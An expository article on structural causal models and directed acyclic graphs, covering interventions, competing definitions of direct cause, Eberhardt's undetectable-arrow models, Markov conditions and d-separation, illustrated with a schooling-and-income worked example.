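# Structural causal models and directed acyclic graphs: how causal skeletons and pairwise causal effects are defined

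## What a structural causal model is

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of how the quantities in a system get their values. It has one equation for each quantity, with that quantity's direct causes on the right-hand side, along with a noise term for everything the modeller has left out. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a graph, which is called a directed acyclic graph (DAG) if no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Epidemiologists, economists, sociologists and computer scientists use SCMs and DAGs together to state causal assumptions exactly and to work out what follows from them, such as which variables are directly connected and how much a change in one would change another.

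Suppose a survey finds that people with more schooling earn more. This correlation describes the population as it is, whereas the claim that schooling raises income predicts what would happen if someone changed how much schooling people get. The correlation could be just as strong if rich families bought their children both long schooling and good jobs, in which case an extra year of school might not raise anyone's pay. *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2010) calls a concept associational if it can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables (how often each combination of values occurs), and causal if it cannot. Even complete statistics on symptoms and diseases are not enough to determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. A structural causal model (SCM) includes the missing information explicitly.

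### The probability it needs

A random variable is a quantity that takes different values for different members of a population, with some probability for each value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), for instance, codes education from 0 (no high school diploma) to 5 (a doctorate) and measures income in dollars per year before tax.

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases where B holds, and equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). A and B are independent if P(A | B) = P(A), meaning that learning B does not change the probability of A. Two variables are independent if this holds for every pair of their values. They are independent *conditional on* a third variable if they are independent within each group of cases that share a value of the third.

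*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates these ideas with a dice game. Someone rolls two dice, and an observer sees only their sum and their difference. The difference is zero in 6 of the 36 possible rolls, so a zero difference has probability 1/6. If the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the probability of a zero difference is 1. The sum and difference are therefore dependent. If the observer instead announces "two" whatever the dice show, the probability of a zero difference remains 1/6, because fixing the reported sum does not change the dice.

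### The definition

Bareinboim and colleagues define an SCM as a package of four things:

- noise variables U (also called exogenous variables), whose values come from outside the model;
- modelled variables V (also called endogenous), whose values come from inside it;
- functions F, one for each modelled variable, giving its value from some of the other modelled variables, its parents, and some of the noise;
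- a probability distribution P(U) over the noise.

A structural causal model sets the value of each modelled variable V_i by v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i), where pa_i are the values of its parents and u_i the values of its noise.

The functions are deterministic, so all randomness comes from the noise. If the equations contain no cycles, fixing every noise value gives each modelled variable exactly one value. These values can be computed by solving the equations in order, with causes before effects. One setting of all the noise values often corresponds to one unit in the population, such as a patient or a student. The probability of an event is the total probability of the noise settings that produce it. In the dice game, the two dice are the noise, and the sum and the difference are the modelled variables.

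The left-pointing arrow in the formula shows that a structural equation is an assignment, much like a line in a computer program, in which the right side determines the left but not the reverse. Let x be the severity of a disease and y the severity of a symptom, and write, as Pearl does, y = βx + u_Y. Algebra allows us to rearrange this into x = (y − u_Y)/β, which is numerically correct for every patient. Read causally, however, the rearranged equation wrongly implies that relieving the symptom with a painkiller would make the disease less severe. For this reason, Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, prefer to avoid the usual term "structural equation" and write := instead of an equals sign. Many authors keep the equals sign and rely on the reader to remember that it denotes an assignment.

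The noise term u_Y in a structural equation is also easy to confuse with a regression residual. u_Y stands for real factors, such as genes and living conditions, that affect the symptom when the disease is held constant. These factors may well be correlated with the disease. A regression residual is the part of the outcome that the fitted line leaves unexplained, and it is uncorrelated with the predictors by construction. Fitting the line therefore does not show whether u_Y is correlated with the disease.

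Not everyone accepts this reading of equations. Pearl quotes the statistician Paul Holland, who wrote in 1995 that the only meaning he had ever found in the equation y = a + bx + ε was as shorthand for the conditional distribution of y given x. Holland is right about regression equations, which look identical to structural equations on paper. According to *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), an equation is structural because it comes with a rule for what happens when someone removes or replaces other equations in the system. The worked example below applies this rule.

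### A worked example

Five variables describe a person: family wealth Z, schooling X, occupational rank M, income Y and credit score S. Each is measured on a scale where 0 is the population average. The coefficients are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

- Z = U_Z
- X = Z + U_X
- M = 0.5X + U_M
- Y = 0.4X + 0.6M + 0.8Z + U_Y
- S = X + Y + U_S

The five noise variables are independent of one another, each with mean 0 and variance 1. U_Y might include health, luck and the state of the local labour market.

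The graph has a node for each modelled variable, with an arrow into it from every modelled variable on the right-hand side of its equation. That gives seven arrows: Z→X, Z→Y, X→M, M→Y, X→Y, X→S and Y→S. Graphs usually omit independent noise terms, with the understanding that every node has one.

The vocabulary for graphs comes mostly from family trees. Y has three *parents*, X, M and Z, and is a *child* of each. The chain Z→X→M makes Z an *ancestor* of M, though not a parent, and M a *descendant* of Z. Peters and colleagues do not count a node among its own descendants, but the Stanford Encyclopedia does. S has no descendants, except itself under the Encyclopedia's convention.

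A *path* is any sequence of joined nodes without repeats, and it may run against the arrows. Between schooling and income there are exactly four:

- X→Y
- X→M→Y
- X←Z→Y
- X→S←Y

Only the paths X→Y and X→M→Y follow the arrows all the way from schooling to income. M is a *mediator* because it lies between X and Y on the second of these. On the path X→S←Y, both arrows point into S, so S is a *collider* on that path. Whether a node is a collider depends on the path. For example, Y is a collider on Z→Y←M but not on M→Y→S.

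The model generates one individual from five noise values, say U_Z = 1, U_X = 1, U_M = 0.5, U_Y = −0.5 and U_S = 1, by computing each variable in order. Family wealth is 1. Schooling is 1 + 1 = 2. Occupational rank is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. Income is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 2.0, and the credit score is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Repeating this with new random draws produces a population, including the correlations among its variables.

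### Intervening

An intervention that sets schooling to 1, written do(X = 1), replaces the equation X = Z + U_X by X = 1 and leaves the other four as they were. One can picture a law that gives everybody the same schooling regardless of family. On the graph, the arrow from Z to X disappears. Solving the altered equations with the same noise values gives the same person under the new regime:

| Variable | Noise | Value in the original model | Value under do(X = 1) |
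|---|---|---|---|
| Family wealth Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Schooling X | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Occupational rank M | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Income Y | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Credit score S | 1 | 5 | 3.3 |

Rank, income and credit score all change, but family wealth does not, because an intervention can affect only the descendants of the variable it sets. U_X is still 1, but it no longer appears in any equation.

Setting schooling to 1 differs from selecting the people whose schooling happens to be 1. In the original model, schooling X is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, wealth and noise, so people with X = 1 have an average family wealth of 0.5. Under do(X = 1), everyone has X = 1 and average family wealth is still 0. Since wealth also raises income directly, people observed with X = 1 earn more on average than the population would if everyone's schooling were set to 1.

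The credit score S is the best single predictor of income among the other four variables, with a correlation of about 0.92, yet do(S = 10) would not change anybody's income, because no arrow leaves S. Peters and colleagues construct a similar case, X_1→Y→X_2, in which the effect X_2 predicts Y better than the cause X_1 does, but only interventions on X_1 change Y.

A treatment can predict better outcomes in observed data even when intervening to give it to everyone would make outcomes worse. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug for a disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. In their model, only resistant patients have hypertension, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with hypertension. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. The hospital's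 records show that 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone received the drug and 40% if it were banned. The 74% is the share of treated patients who are resistant.

### The conventions

Most work with SCMs and their graphs relies on a handful of conventions, which Pearl's writings did much to make standard.

- Each variable has one equation, with that variable alone on the left.

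- The arrows form no cycles. This is what guarantees an order in which to work out the values. Models with feedback exist, but they need extra care.

- The noise terms are independent, which amounts to saying that there is no hidden common cause, meaning no factor outside the model that affects two variables in it. If parental ambition drove both schooling and income, U_X and U_Y would be correlated and the example would break this rule. The remedy in Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, is to bring the factor into the model as an unmeasured variable. Usage varies here. Peters and colleagues write independence into the definition of an SCM, while Bareinboim and colleagues call models that satisfy it "Markovian" and allow others (their drug model is one, since resistance enters the equations for both hypertension and survival). Wang and colleagues point out that even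 Pearl's own textbook uses the name in both senses.

- An equation lists only variables that matter to it. Nobody should write Y = 0 × X + U_Y and then draw an arrow from X. For Peters and colleagues this is bookkeeping that prevents redundant descriptions, with no assumption about the world behind it.

- An intervention on one variable leaves the equations of all the others intact, a property that goes by the names of autonomy and modularity. This one can be false. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that alter how patients report their outcomes, in which case the outcome's equation has changed along with the treatment's.

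Leaving a variable out of an equation, however, is a substantive assumption. Pearl stresses that the causal assumptions in a diagram lie in its missing arrows. The worked example has ten pairs of variables and seven arrows. The three pairs without an arrow are wealth and rank, wealth and credit score, and rank and credit score. Leaving Z out of the equation for M means that, among people with the same schooling, coming from a rich family doesn't help anyone reach a higher rank. A sociologist might well dispute this assumption, which the graph makes easy to see.

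### What the graph discards

A causal graph omits much of the information in the equations. If the 0.4 in the income equation were changed to 40 or −0.4, the graph would have the same seven arrows, even though −0.4 reverses the sign of schooling's direct influence on income. The graph also omits the noise distribution and the form of each function. In a gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the height of the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not). The graph has an arrow from each of these variables to the flame, but it doesn't show that gas without ignition gives no flame.

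Leaving the functions and noise distributions out of the graph is useful because anything one can prove from the graph alone holds for every set of functions and every noise distribution that fits it. A researcher who is fairly sure which variables affect which, but doesn't know whether the relationships are linear, can therefore still draw some conclusions.

### Origins

The American geneticist Sewall Wright invented path analysis in 1918 and developed it in papers of 1920 and 1921, according to *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024). Wright drew an arrow for each direct cause and attached a number to it, assuming linear relations and no loops. He used the method to estimate that heredity accounted for about 42% of the variation in the coat patterns of a stock of guinea pigs. The causal structure had to come from prior knowledge. In a 1943 paper, the economist Trygve Haavelmo asked what would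 happen to consumption if a government held national income at a fixed level, and answered by changing the income equation and keeping the rest. *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo* (Heckman and Pinto, 2015) calls that paper and its 1944 successor the first rigorous treatment of causality. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) also traces the modern treatment of interventions to Haavelmo, though *Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2022) credits Wright with first writing down mathematically that X causes Y and not the reverse. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified Haavelmo's step by "wiping out" the equation. Around 1991 the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines translated that into removing arrows from a graph, and Pearl has said that a slide in a lecture Spirtes gave in Uppsala that year was the key to the whole account. Pearl's 1995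 paper and his book *Causality* (2000) then dropped the requirement that the equations be linear or have any particular form.

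## What an arrow means

The worked example has an arrow from schooling X to income Y because X stands on the right-hand side of the equation for Y. That is partly a fact about how somebody chose to write the equation, and theorists have two stricter definitions of a direct cause that don't depend on the writing. Relative to a given set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y

- by the *appearance* definition, if X appears in the equation for Y;
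- by the *functional* definition, if no equivalent equation for Y omits X;
- by the *interventionist* definition, if some intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while other interventions hold all the remaining variables in the set fixed.

The interventionist definition comes from the philosopher James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003). All three definitions yield the same seven arrows in the worked example, but they yield different arrows in some other models.

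### Writing a variable down and using it

The appearance definition works only if everyone leaves out of each equation the variables that make no difference to it. The functional definition excludes such variables itself. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, call X a "functional parent" of Y when no equation without X is equivalent to Y's equation. Two equations for Y are equivalent if, for all noise values except a set with probability zero, the same values of Y satisfy both, whatever values the other modelled variables take. For example, if a noise term e equals −1 or 1 with equal probability, then e² + e − 1 is equivalent to e. The two expressions differ at e = 0, but that value has probability zero.

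Some recent work distinguishes the direct effects a graph allows from those in the equations. In *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026), an equation depends on a variable if changing that variable alone can change the result. Every dependence needs an arrow, but an arrow can exist without a dependence, and a model is "exact" when the two match. Wang and colleagues likewise take an arrow to mean that a direct effect is possible and a missing arrow to mean that there is none. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) instead assumes that the sets of parents are minimal, so every arrow must correspond to a dependence. Suppose a sociologist is unsure whether family wealth (Z) directly affects occupational rank (M). Drawing Z→M is cautious if arrows mark possible effects, but in an exact model the arrow also claims that the effect exists, which could be wrong.

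### Testing an arrow by intervention

Let W stand for every variable in the set other than X and Y. By the interventionist definition, X is a direct cause of Y if there are two values x and x′ of X, and one setting w of the others, for which

P(Y | do(X = x, W = w)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x′, W = w)).

In the worked example, we can test X→Y by setting wealth, rank and credit score to 0. Income is then 0.4X + U_Y, which averages 0 if schooling is set to 0 and 0.4 if it is set to 1. The two distributions differ, so the arrow belongs in the graph.

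The arrow Z→M is missing because changing wealth makes no difference to rank when schooling, income and credit score are set to fixed values, whatever those values are. With schooling set to x, rank is 0.5x + U_M for every value of wealth. Wealth does affect rank indirectly if schooling is free to respond, since raising wealth by 1 raises average schooling by 1 and average rank by 0.5.

The other variables must be held fixed by intervention. If a researcher instead compares people who happen to have the same schooling, income and credit score, rank is about 0.35 lower for each extra unit of family wealth. This is because, among people with equal incomes, those who get more of their income from family wealth must get less from rank or luck. Intervening on income creates no such pattern, because income then no longer depends on any of its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's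 *Causation and Manipulability* therefore requires a separate intervention for each variable held fixed, independent of the others and of the intervention on X.

The same entry uses cancelling routes to distinguish a direct cause from a "total" cause, which is a variable that changes the effect when nothing else is held fixed. If the 0.4 in the income equation were −0.3, it would cancel the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 contributed by the route through rank, and intervening on schooling alone would not change anyone's income. Schooling would still be a direct cause, because with rank held fixed by intervention, each additional unit of schooling would change income by −0.3.

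Applying the definition generally requires experiments, but there are exceptions. Chen and Bhatia (2025), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, study programs that predict an outcome from a list of input features. The prediction cannot affect the inputs, and no hidden common cause affects both an input and the prediction. If every combination of inputs also has positive probability, a feature is a direct cause of the prediction exactly when the two remain dependent given all the other features, which can be tested with observational data. Their example also shows that the arrows depend on what each variable stands for. In their graph of a patient, changing the prescription has no effect on the symptom. But changing the prescription may affect the output of a program that predicts the symptom from age, disease and prescription, in which case the graph of the prediction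 needs an arrow from the prescription to the predicted symptom.

### Why one setting is enough

The inequality has to hold for only one setting of the other variables. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* explains why, using a car as an example. A full fuel tank affects whether the motor starts if the battery is charged, but not if the battery is dead. If the definition required a difference at *every* setting, fuel would not be a direct cause of starting. Neither would the battery, which makes no difference when the tank is empty. The graph would then have no arrow into the motor, even though fuel and battery together determine whether it starts.

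Because this definition is lenient, an arrow may represent an influence that operates at every setting or one that appears only in a rare combination of circumstances.

### Direct relative to what?

Directness depends on which variables are in the set. Drop rank M from the worked example by substituting its equation into the one for income:

Y = 0.4X + 0.6(0.5X + U_M) + 0.8Z + U_Y = 0.7X + 0.8Z + (0.6U_M + U_Y).

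The coefficient on X→Y is now 0.7 because it includes the effect through rank, and U_M is now part of the noise. Nothing about schooling or income has changed, and the smaller model predicts the same results for every experiment on the four remaining variables.

Adding a variable can remove an arrow. Suppose schooling X raises income Y at a given rank only by teaching skills K, with K = X + U_K, and 0.4K replaces 0.4X in the income equation. Once K is in the set, the test for X→Y holds skills fixed. Schooling then makes no further difference to income, so the path X→K→Y replaces the arrow X→Y.

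Dropping a variable can also create an arrow. Without schooling in the set, nothing holds schooling fixed, so an intervention on wealth changes rank and Z→M appears. (U_X then affects both rank and income, which makes it a hidden common cause, a complication that dropping M does not bring.)

A variable can be a direct cause of another relative to one set of variables but not relative to a larger set, so an arrow found in one set can't simply be copied into the graph of another. This happens in any chain. Suppose wealth (Z) affects rank (M) only through schooling (X), so that the correct graph is Z→X→M. Relative to each pair alone, wealth is a direct cause of schooling, schooling is a direct cause of rank, and wealth is a direct cause of rank. Combining these three findings in one graph adds an arrow Z→M, which falsely implies that wealth changes rank while schooling stays fixed.

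### The dispute over relativity

Michael Strevens objected in 2007 that Woodward's theory makes causation depend on one's perspective. McCain (2015) sets out the argument in *Interventionism Defended*. The objection mainly concerns the broader notion of a *contributing cause*. Roughly, X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X changes Y while the variables off that chain stay fixed. If every link is relative to a set of variables, the chain seems to be relative too.

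Woodward replied in 2008 that whether X is a direct cause of Y depends on the set of variables, but whether X causes Y does not. He counts X as a contributing cause of Y, without qualification, if it is one relative to at least one set of variables. This reply works only if X remains a contributing cause when variables are added to the set. Otherwise, a more detailed set could undermine the claim that X causes Y.

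Strevens argued that a variable can stop counting as a cause when other variables are added to the set. In his example, an experimenter wants to know whether drinking bottled water causes heart disease, and gets people to drink more of it by feeding them salty food. Salt raises the risk of heart disease, so water drinking and heart disease rise together. In a small set of variables, he claimed, feeding people salt counts as an intervention on water drinking, so water drinking counts as a cause of heart disease. If the set also includes hardening of the arteries, it shows the separate route from salt to heart disease. Feeding people salt then no longer counts as an intervention on water drinking, and water drinking no longer counts as a cause.

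McCain answers that salt never qualified as an intervention on water drinking, because such an intervention must not affect heart disease by a route that bypasses water. An experimenter could lock the subjects in a room with a fixed ration of water, vary the salt and watch the rate of disease change. This experiment involves only salt, water and disease, so the experimenter can detect the bypass without mentioning arteries.

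I see no problem with this in the simple case, but Strevens had a harder one, in which salty food sometimes leads people to drink red wine instead of water, and the wine offsets the harm from the salt. McCain again has the experimenter provide only salty food and a limited supply of water. But keeping wine out of the room amounts to fixing a variable that is not in the set. For a version in which the wine must stay available, McCain proposes making people drink so much water that they leave the wine alone, but this also controls wine drinking, though less obviously.

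Woodward's reply has an awkward consequence even if McCain is right. In the cancelling version of the worked example, with −0.3 in place of 0.4, schooling is not a direct cause of income relative to those two variables alone, because no intervention on schooling changes income. But it is a contributing cause without qualification, because its influence would show up in a set that includes rank. So schooling is a cause of income and no variable in the two-variable set lies between them, yet it is not a direct cause. No experiment on schooling and income alone could distinguish this from schooling having no influence at all.

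It seems better to accept that both notions are relative. If "direct" were reserved for pairs between which no further variable could ever be inserted, practically every arrow in the social sciences would be false. Causal claims are still less subjective than Strevens's complaint suggests, because once somebody has chosen the variables, the results of experiments on them are matters of fact.

### A parent that changes no distribution

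The functional and interventionist definitions give different results in a two-variable model from Bongers and colleagues. In this model, A = E_A and B = A × E_B, where the two noise terms are independent and each equals −1 or 1 with probability ½. No equivalent equation for B omits A, so A is a functional parent of B. But B equals 1 with probability ½ whether A is set to 1 or −1, so A is not a direct cause of B by the interventionist definition.

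For example, A could be whether a patient takes a drug (1) or not (−1), and B whether the patient recovers (1) or not (−1). Half the population recovers only with the drug and the other half only without it. A randomised trial of any size would show no average effect, even though the drug determines whether each patient recovers.

The result depends on the noise being exactly symmetric. If E_B equals 1 with probability 0.6, then 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it, and A is a direct cause under both definitions. Bongers and colleagues prove that, in models without problematic feedback, every interventionist direct cause is also a functional parent, so the definitions can differ only when a functional parent is not an interventionist direct cause. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017), a study in logic, likewise finds that the graph of Woodward's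 direct causes may have fewer arrows than the graph drawn from the equations.

Replacing the second equation by B = E_B gives a model without the arrow that predicts the same distributions under every intervention, but the two models differ about what would have happened to individuals. If a patient did not take the drug and recovered, then A = −1 and B = 1. In the original model, E_B must then be −1, so the patient would not have recovered with the drug, whereas in the replacement the patient recovers either way. This is a reason to prefer the functional definition if arrows are meant to support claims about what would have happened to a particular person.

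### Eberhardt's two models

The hidden arrow from A to B can be detected if E_B is added to the set of variables, because an intervention can then hold E_B at 1 while A changes. Eberhardt constructs a case where the hidden arrow is harder to detect. Model C ("chain") and model T ("triangle") both have three observed variables, x, y and z, and two unobserved ones, u and v. Each variable is either 0 or 1. In both models, x affects y, y affects z, u affects x and z, and v affects y and z. Model T also has the arrow x→z.

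In model C, z equals 1 with probability 0.8, except when u, v and y are all 0, where the probability is 0.2. Model T has the same probabilities but for two entries, both with u = x = y = 1:

| Value of v (with u = y = 1) | Probability of that v | P(z = 1) in T, x = 1 | P(z = 1) in T, x = 0 | P(z = 1) in C, either x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
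| Average over v | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When u = v = y = 1 in model T, the probability of z = 1 is 0.65 if x is set to 1 and 0.8 if x is set to 0. So x is a direct cause of z relative to all five variables. But an experimenter who can't see v observes only the average over v, which is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.8 when x is set to 1. Passive observation gives the same average. When x = 1, the probability of y = 1 is 0.8 for both values of v, so seeing y = 1 gives no information about v and the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

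As a result, T and C have the same distribution over x, y and z in passive observation and in every experiment that randomises one or two of these variables. Relative to {x, y, z}, x is therefore not a direct cause of z in either model. Neither u nor v lies on a route from x to z, so this is not a case of an omitted mediator. A scientist who could run unlimited randomised trials on the observed variables would still miss the arrow.

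### What the repairs cost

Eberhardt gives two reasons not to address the problem by restricting the definition to sets of variables with no hidden common causes. First, much of science works with sets that do have them. Second, the restriction wouldn't help, because the decisive experiment intervenes on both x and y, which cuts the arrows u→x and v→y. The unobserved variables u and v then influence only z, so they are ordinary noise and the set already meets the condition. Requiring the condition to hold before any intervention as well would exclude model T, but it would also exclude even more of science.

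A different restriction is faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independencies beyond those the graph implies, extended here to data from experiments. Model T violates it, but only because its probabilities balance exactly, and probabilities drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero chance of doing so. With a finite sample, however, an approximate balance is enough to hide the arrow. Eberhardt also shows that whenever v makes no difference to y at one value of x, a model shaped like C has a counterpart shaped like T that no such experiment can distinguish from it. In some deterministic versions, the undetected influence of x switches z from 0 to 1. Faithfulness would also exclude deterministic relations in general, although experiments can identify many of them.

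Requiring linear equations also works, although many real relations are not linear. In a linear model, x adds the same amount to z whatever u and v are, so there are no differing effects to average out. This is why the worked example avoids the problem.

A different kind of experiment does reveal an influence of x, which is a problem for the simplest conclusion, that x isn't a direct cause relative to x, y and z if no experiment on those three reveals an influence. The interventions so far have all been *hard*, or "surgical", which means they set a variable and cut it off from its usual causes. A *soft* intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. Fixing everyone's income at the same figure is a hard intervention, while giving each person an extra $5,000 is a soft one, since education and the other usual causes still affect income.

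Suppose a soft intervention on y raises the probability that y = 1 from 0.8 to 0.85 when x and v are both 1. Seeing x = y = 1 is now slight evidence that v = 1, where x lowers the probability that z = 1, so x's opposing effects on z no longer cancel. The probability that all three observed variables equal 1 becomes 0.24856 in model T and 0.24928 in model C. Detecting a gap this small would take hundreds of thousands of observations, but in principle the arrow is detectable without observing u or v.

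Woodward's definition holds y fixed, so it doesn't use this experiment, which intervenes softly on y. Rewriting the definition to allow soft interventions creates other problems. A hard intervention requires no knowledge of the variable's causes. For example, a coin toss can assign people to treatment regardless of what would otherwise have decided it. But the soft intervention just described targets cases where v = 1, and the experimenter can't see v. Changing the response of y at v = 1 and x = 0 instead would reveal nothing. It is also unclear when two models undergo the *same* soft intervention. In model T, one can change the probability of z at u = v = x = y = 1 without changing its probability when x = 0 and the other values stay the same. In model C, these two probabilities can't be changed separately, because the probability of z doesn't depend on x.

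Eberhardt concludes that no repair keeps everything that made the definition attractive. If the definition allows only hard interventions, it stays close to what experimenters do but misses an influence that a clever experimenter could demonstrate. Allowing soft interventions captures that influence but loses the link to practicable experiments. Eberhardt doesn't regard this as an inconsistency in Woodward's account. The hard version is good enough for most uses of graphs, as long as readers don't take "no arrow relative to these variables" to mean "no influence on anyone".

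### Arrows without equations

The interventionist definition uses only distributions, so one can build a causal model from distributions alone. A *causal Bayesian network* consists of a DAG and a family of probability distributions, one for passive observation and one for each possible intervention. Every variable that an intervention does not target must keep the same conditional distribution given its parents. Wang and colleagues call this a causal DAG model.

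The passive distribution in the worked example is a product with one factor for each variable,

P(z) P(x | z) P(m | x) P(y | x, m, z) P(s | x, y).

The intervention do(X = 1) deletes the factor for X and puts 1 for x in the others:

P(z) P(m | X = 1) P(y | X = 1, m, z) P(s | X = 1, y).

The missing arrow Z→M means that the factor for rank does not involve wealth, so once schooling is set, intervening on wealth cannot change the distribution of rank. An arrow that is present only allows such a change, unless the graph is also required to have no unnecessary arrows.

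*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) also distinguishes causal graphical models from structural causal models, and notes that some causal model underlies any observational distribution. The arrows must therefore get their meaning from the distributions under intervention, not from passive data alone. But a causal Bayesian network has no equations that determine how a particular person would respond. The two drug models above, with and without the arrow, have the same distributions under every intervention, so the same network represents both.

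Most of this work takes the graph as given and checks whether the distributions fit it. Sadeghi and Soo (2023), in *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions*, instead derive the graph from the distributions. They start with the family of distributions that result from randomising each variable separately, and state axioms that the family should satisfy. They then define direct causes by conditional independence within these distributions. Their definition never requires intervening on more than one variable at a time, whereas Woodward's test may require intervening on all but one. However, one central axiom is that causes are transitive, so that if schooling causes rank and rank causes income, schooling causes income. The cancelling version of the worked example violates this axiom. Sadeghi and Soo also identify graphs in which intervening on only one variable at a time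 can misidentify a direct cause.

Probabilities are not essential either. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) treats laws that allow several outcomes without saying how likely each one is. Its current text adopts Wysocki's 2026 proposal: X is a direct cause of Y if intervening on X, with the other variables fixed, changes the *range* of values open to Y. The paper proves that its basic logical language cannot express this relation, so it builds its axioms around a "visible" direct cause instead. It warns that this is only a technical tool, because two models with the same causal laws can have different visible direct causes. Wysocki's definition is stricter than Woodward's. If the noise in the worked example is normally distributed, income can take any value at any level of schooling. The arrow X→Y then disappears unless the set of variables includes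 the noise, even though a unit of schooling still changes average income by 0.4 with everything else held fixed.

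## Which independences a causal graph implies

Observational data contain traces of the graph that produced them, in the form of independences between variables. The worked example shows where these come from. Any joint distribution can be split into conditional probabilities one variable at a time. Taking causes before effects gives

P(z, x, m, y, s) = P(z) P(x | z) P(m | x, z) P(y | x, m, z) P(s | x, m, y, z).

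This is true of any five variables. The structural equations then shorten two of the factors. Occupational rank is 0.5X + U_M, and U_M is independent of the noise that produced wealth and schooling. Among people with schooling x, rank is therefore distributed as 0.5x + U_M whatever their family's wealth, so P(m | x, z) = P(m | x). By the same reasoning, the credit score depends only on schooling and income once those are known. The result is the product from the previous section,

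P(z) P(x | z) P(m | x) P(y | x, m, z) P(s | x, y),

with one factor for each variable given its parents. Every acyclic SCM with independent noise has a distribution of this form, which is known as the Markov factorisation. The independence of the noise is essential. If a hidden common cause made U_M correlate with U_Z, a person's family wealth would be evidence about U_M, and z would have to stay in the factor for rank.

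The factorisation also takes fewer numbers to specify. If each variable had three levels, an unrestricted joint probability table would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, whereas the five factors would need 2 + 6 + 6 + 54 + 18 = 86.

### The Markov conditions

Two other conditions are equivalent to this restriction. One is the *local Markov condition*, which holds if each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. In the worked example, this has only two nontrivial consequences: rank is independent of wealth given schooling, and the credit score is independent of wealth and rank given schooling and income. These correspond to the three missing arrows.

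The *global Markov condition* holds if, for any sets of variables A, B and C, A and B are independent given C whenever C blocks every path between them, in a sense defined below. Peters and colleagues state that the factorisation, the local condition and the global condition are equivalent if the joint distribution has a density, a function that gives the relative probability of each combination of values. Discrete variables always have one, and so do the usual continuous models.

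The Markov condition follows from an SCM with independent noise, although some textbooks assume it from the start. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) therefore treat the substantive assumption as being that an SCM over the chosen variables describes the system at all, rather than the Markov condition.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A path with three nodes can have three shapes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, illustrate them with student life.

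In a **chain**, A→B→C, A influences C through B. For example, finals season brings more students to campus, and they buy more bubble tea, so the season and bubble tea sales are dependent. But if the season affects sales only through the number of students on campus, then someone who knows that number can't predict sales any better by also knowing the season.

In a **fork**, A←B→C, the middle node is a common cause. For example, a heavy courseload leads students to drink more caffeine and also lowers their grades. Caffeine and grades are therefore correlated, but not among students with equal courseloads. A chain implies the same independences as a fork, so we cannot distinguish the two from independences alone.

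A **collider**, A→B←C, behaves in the opposite way. Procrastination and test anxiety both lower exam grades. Even if they are unrelated among students in general, they become related among students with low grades, because low-scoring students who do not procrastinate are more likely to be anxious than those who do.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced forks and colliders in 1956, but he mistakenly thought that conditioning on the middle node made the outer two independent in colliders as well as forks. Shalizi (2016), in *Discovering Causal Structure from Observations*, suggests that this error may have delayed the development of causal inference by thirty years or more.

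Selecting on a collider produces *Berkson's paradox*, named after a 1946 paper by Joseph Berkson. Peters and colleagues work through a version from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who asked why handsome men are such jerks. Half of all men are handsome and, independently, half are friendly. A man who is both is in a relationship with probability 0.9, and any other man with probability 0.1. The share of friendly men in each group is then:

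| | Handsome men | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 50% | 50% |
| Single men | 10% | 50% |
| Men in a relationship | 90% | 50% |

Among single men, the handsome ones tend to be less friendly, even though looks have no effect on character. The association is reversed among men in relationships.

Reichenbach also proposed the common cause principle, which holds that if two variables are dependent, one causes the other or they have a common cause. Peters and colleagues derive it from the Markov condition. Without conditioning, only a path with no collider can make two variables dependent, and every such path either follows the arrows from one variable to the other or leads from a common ancestor to both. But if the sample was selected on a common effect, as with the single men, two variables can be dependent even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

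### d-separation

The rule for longer paths combines these cases. A set C *blocks* a path if the path contains

- a non-collider that is in C, or
- a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in C.

C *d-separates* two variables if it blocks every path between them. A collider's descendants matter because they are its effects and so carry information about it.

Six paths join wealth Z and rank M in the worked example:

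- Z→X→M
- Z→X→Y←M
- Z→X→S←Y←M
- Z→Y←X→M
- Z→Y→S←X→M
- Z→Y←M

Schooling X is on the first five paths and is not a collider on any of them, so conditioning on X blocks them. The collider Y blocks the last path as long as the conditioning set contains neither Y nor its descendant S. X therefore d-separates Z from M.

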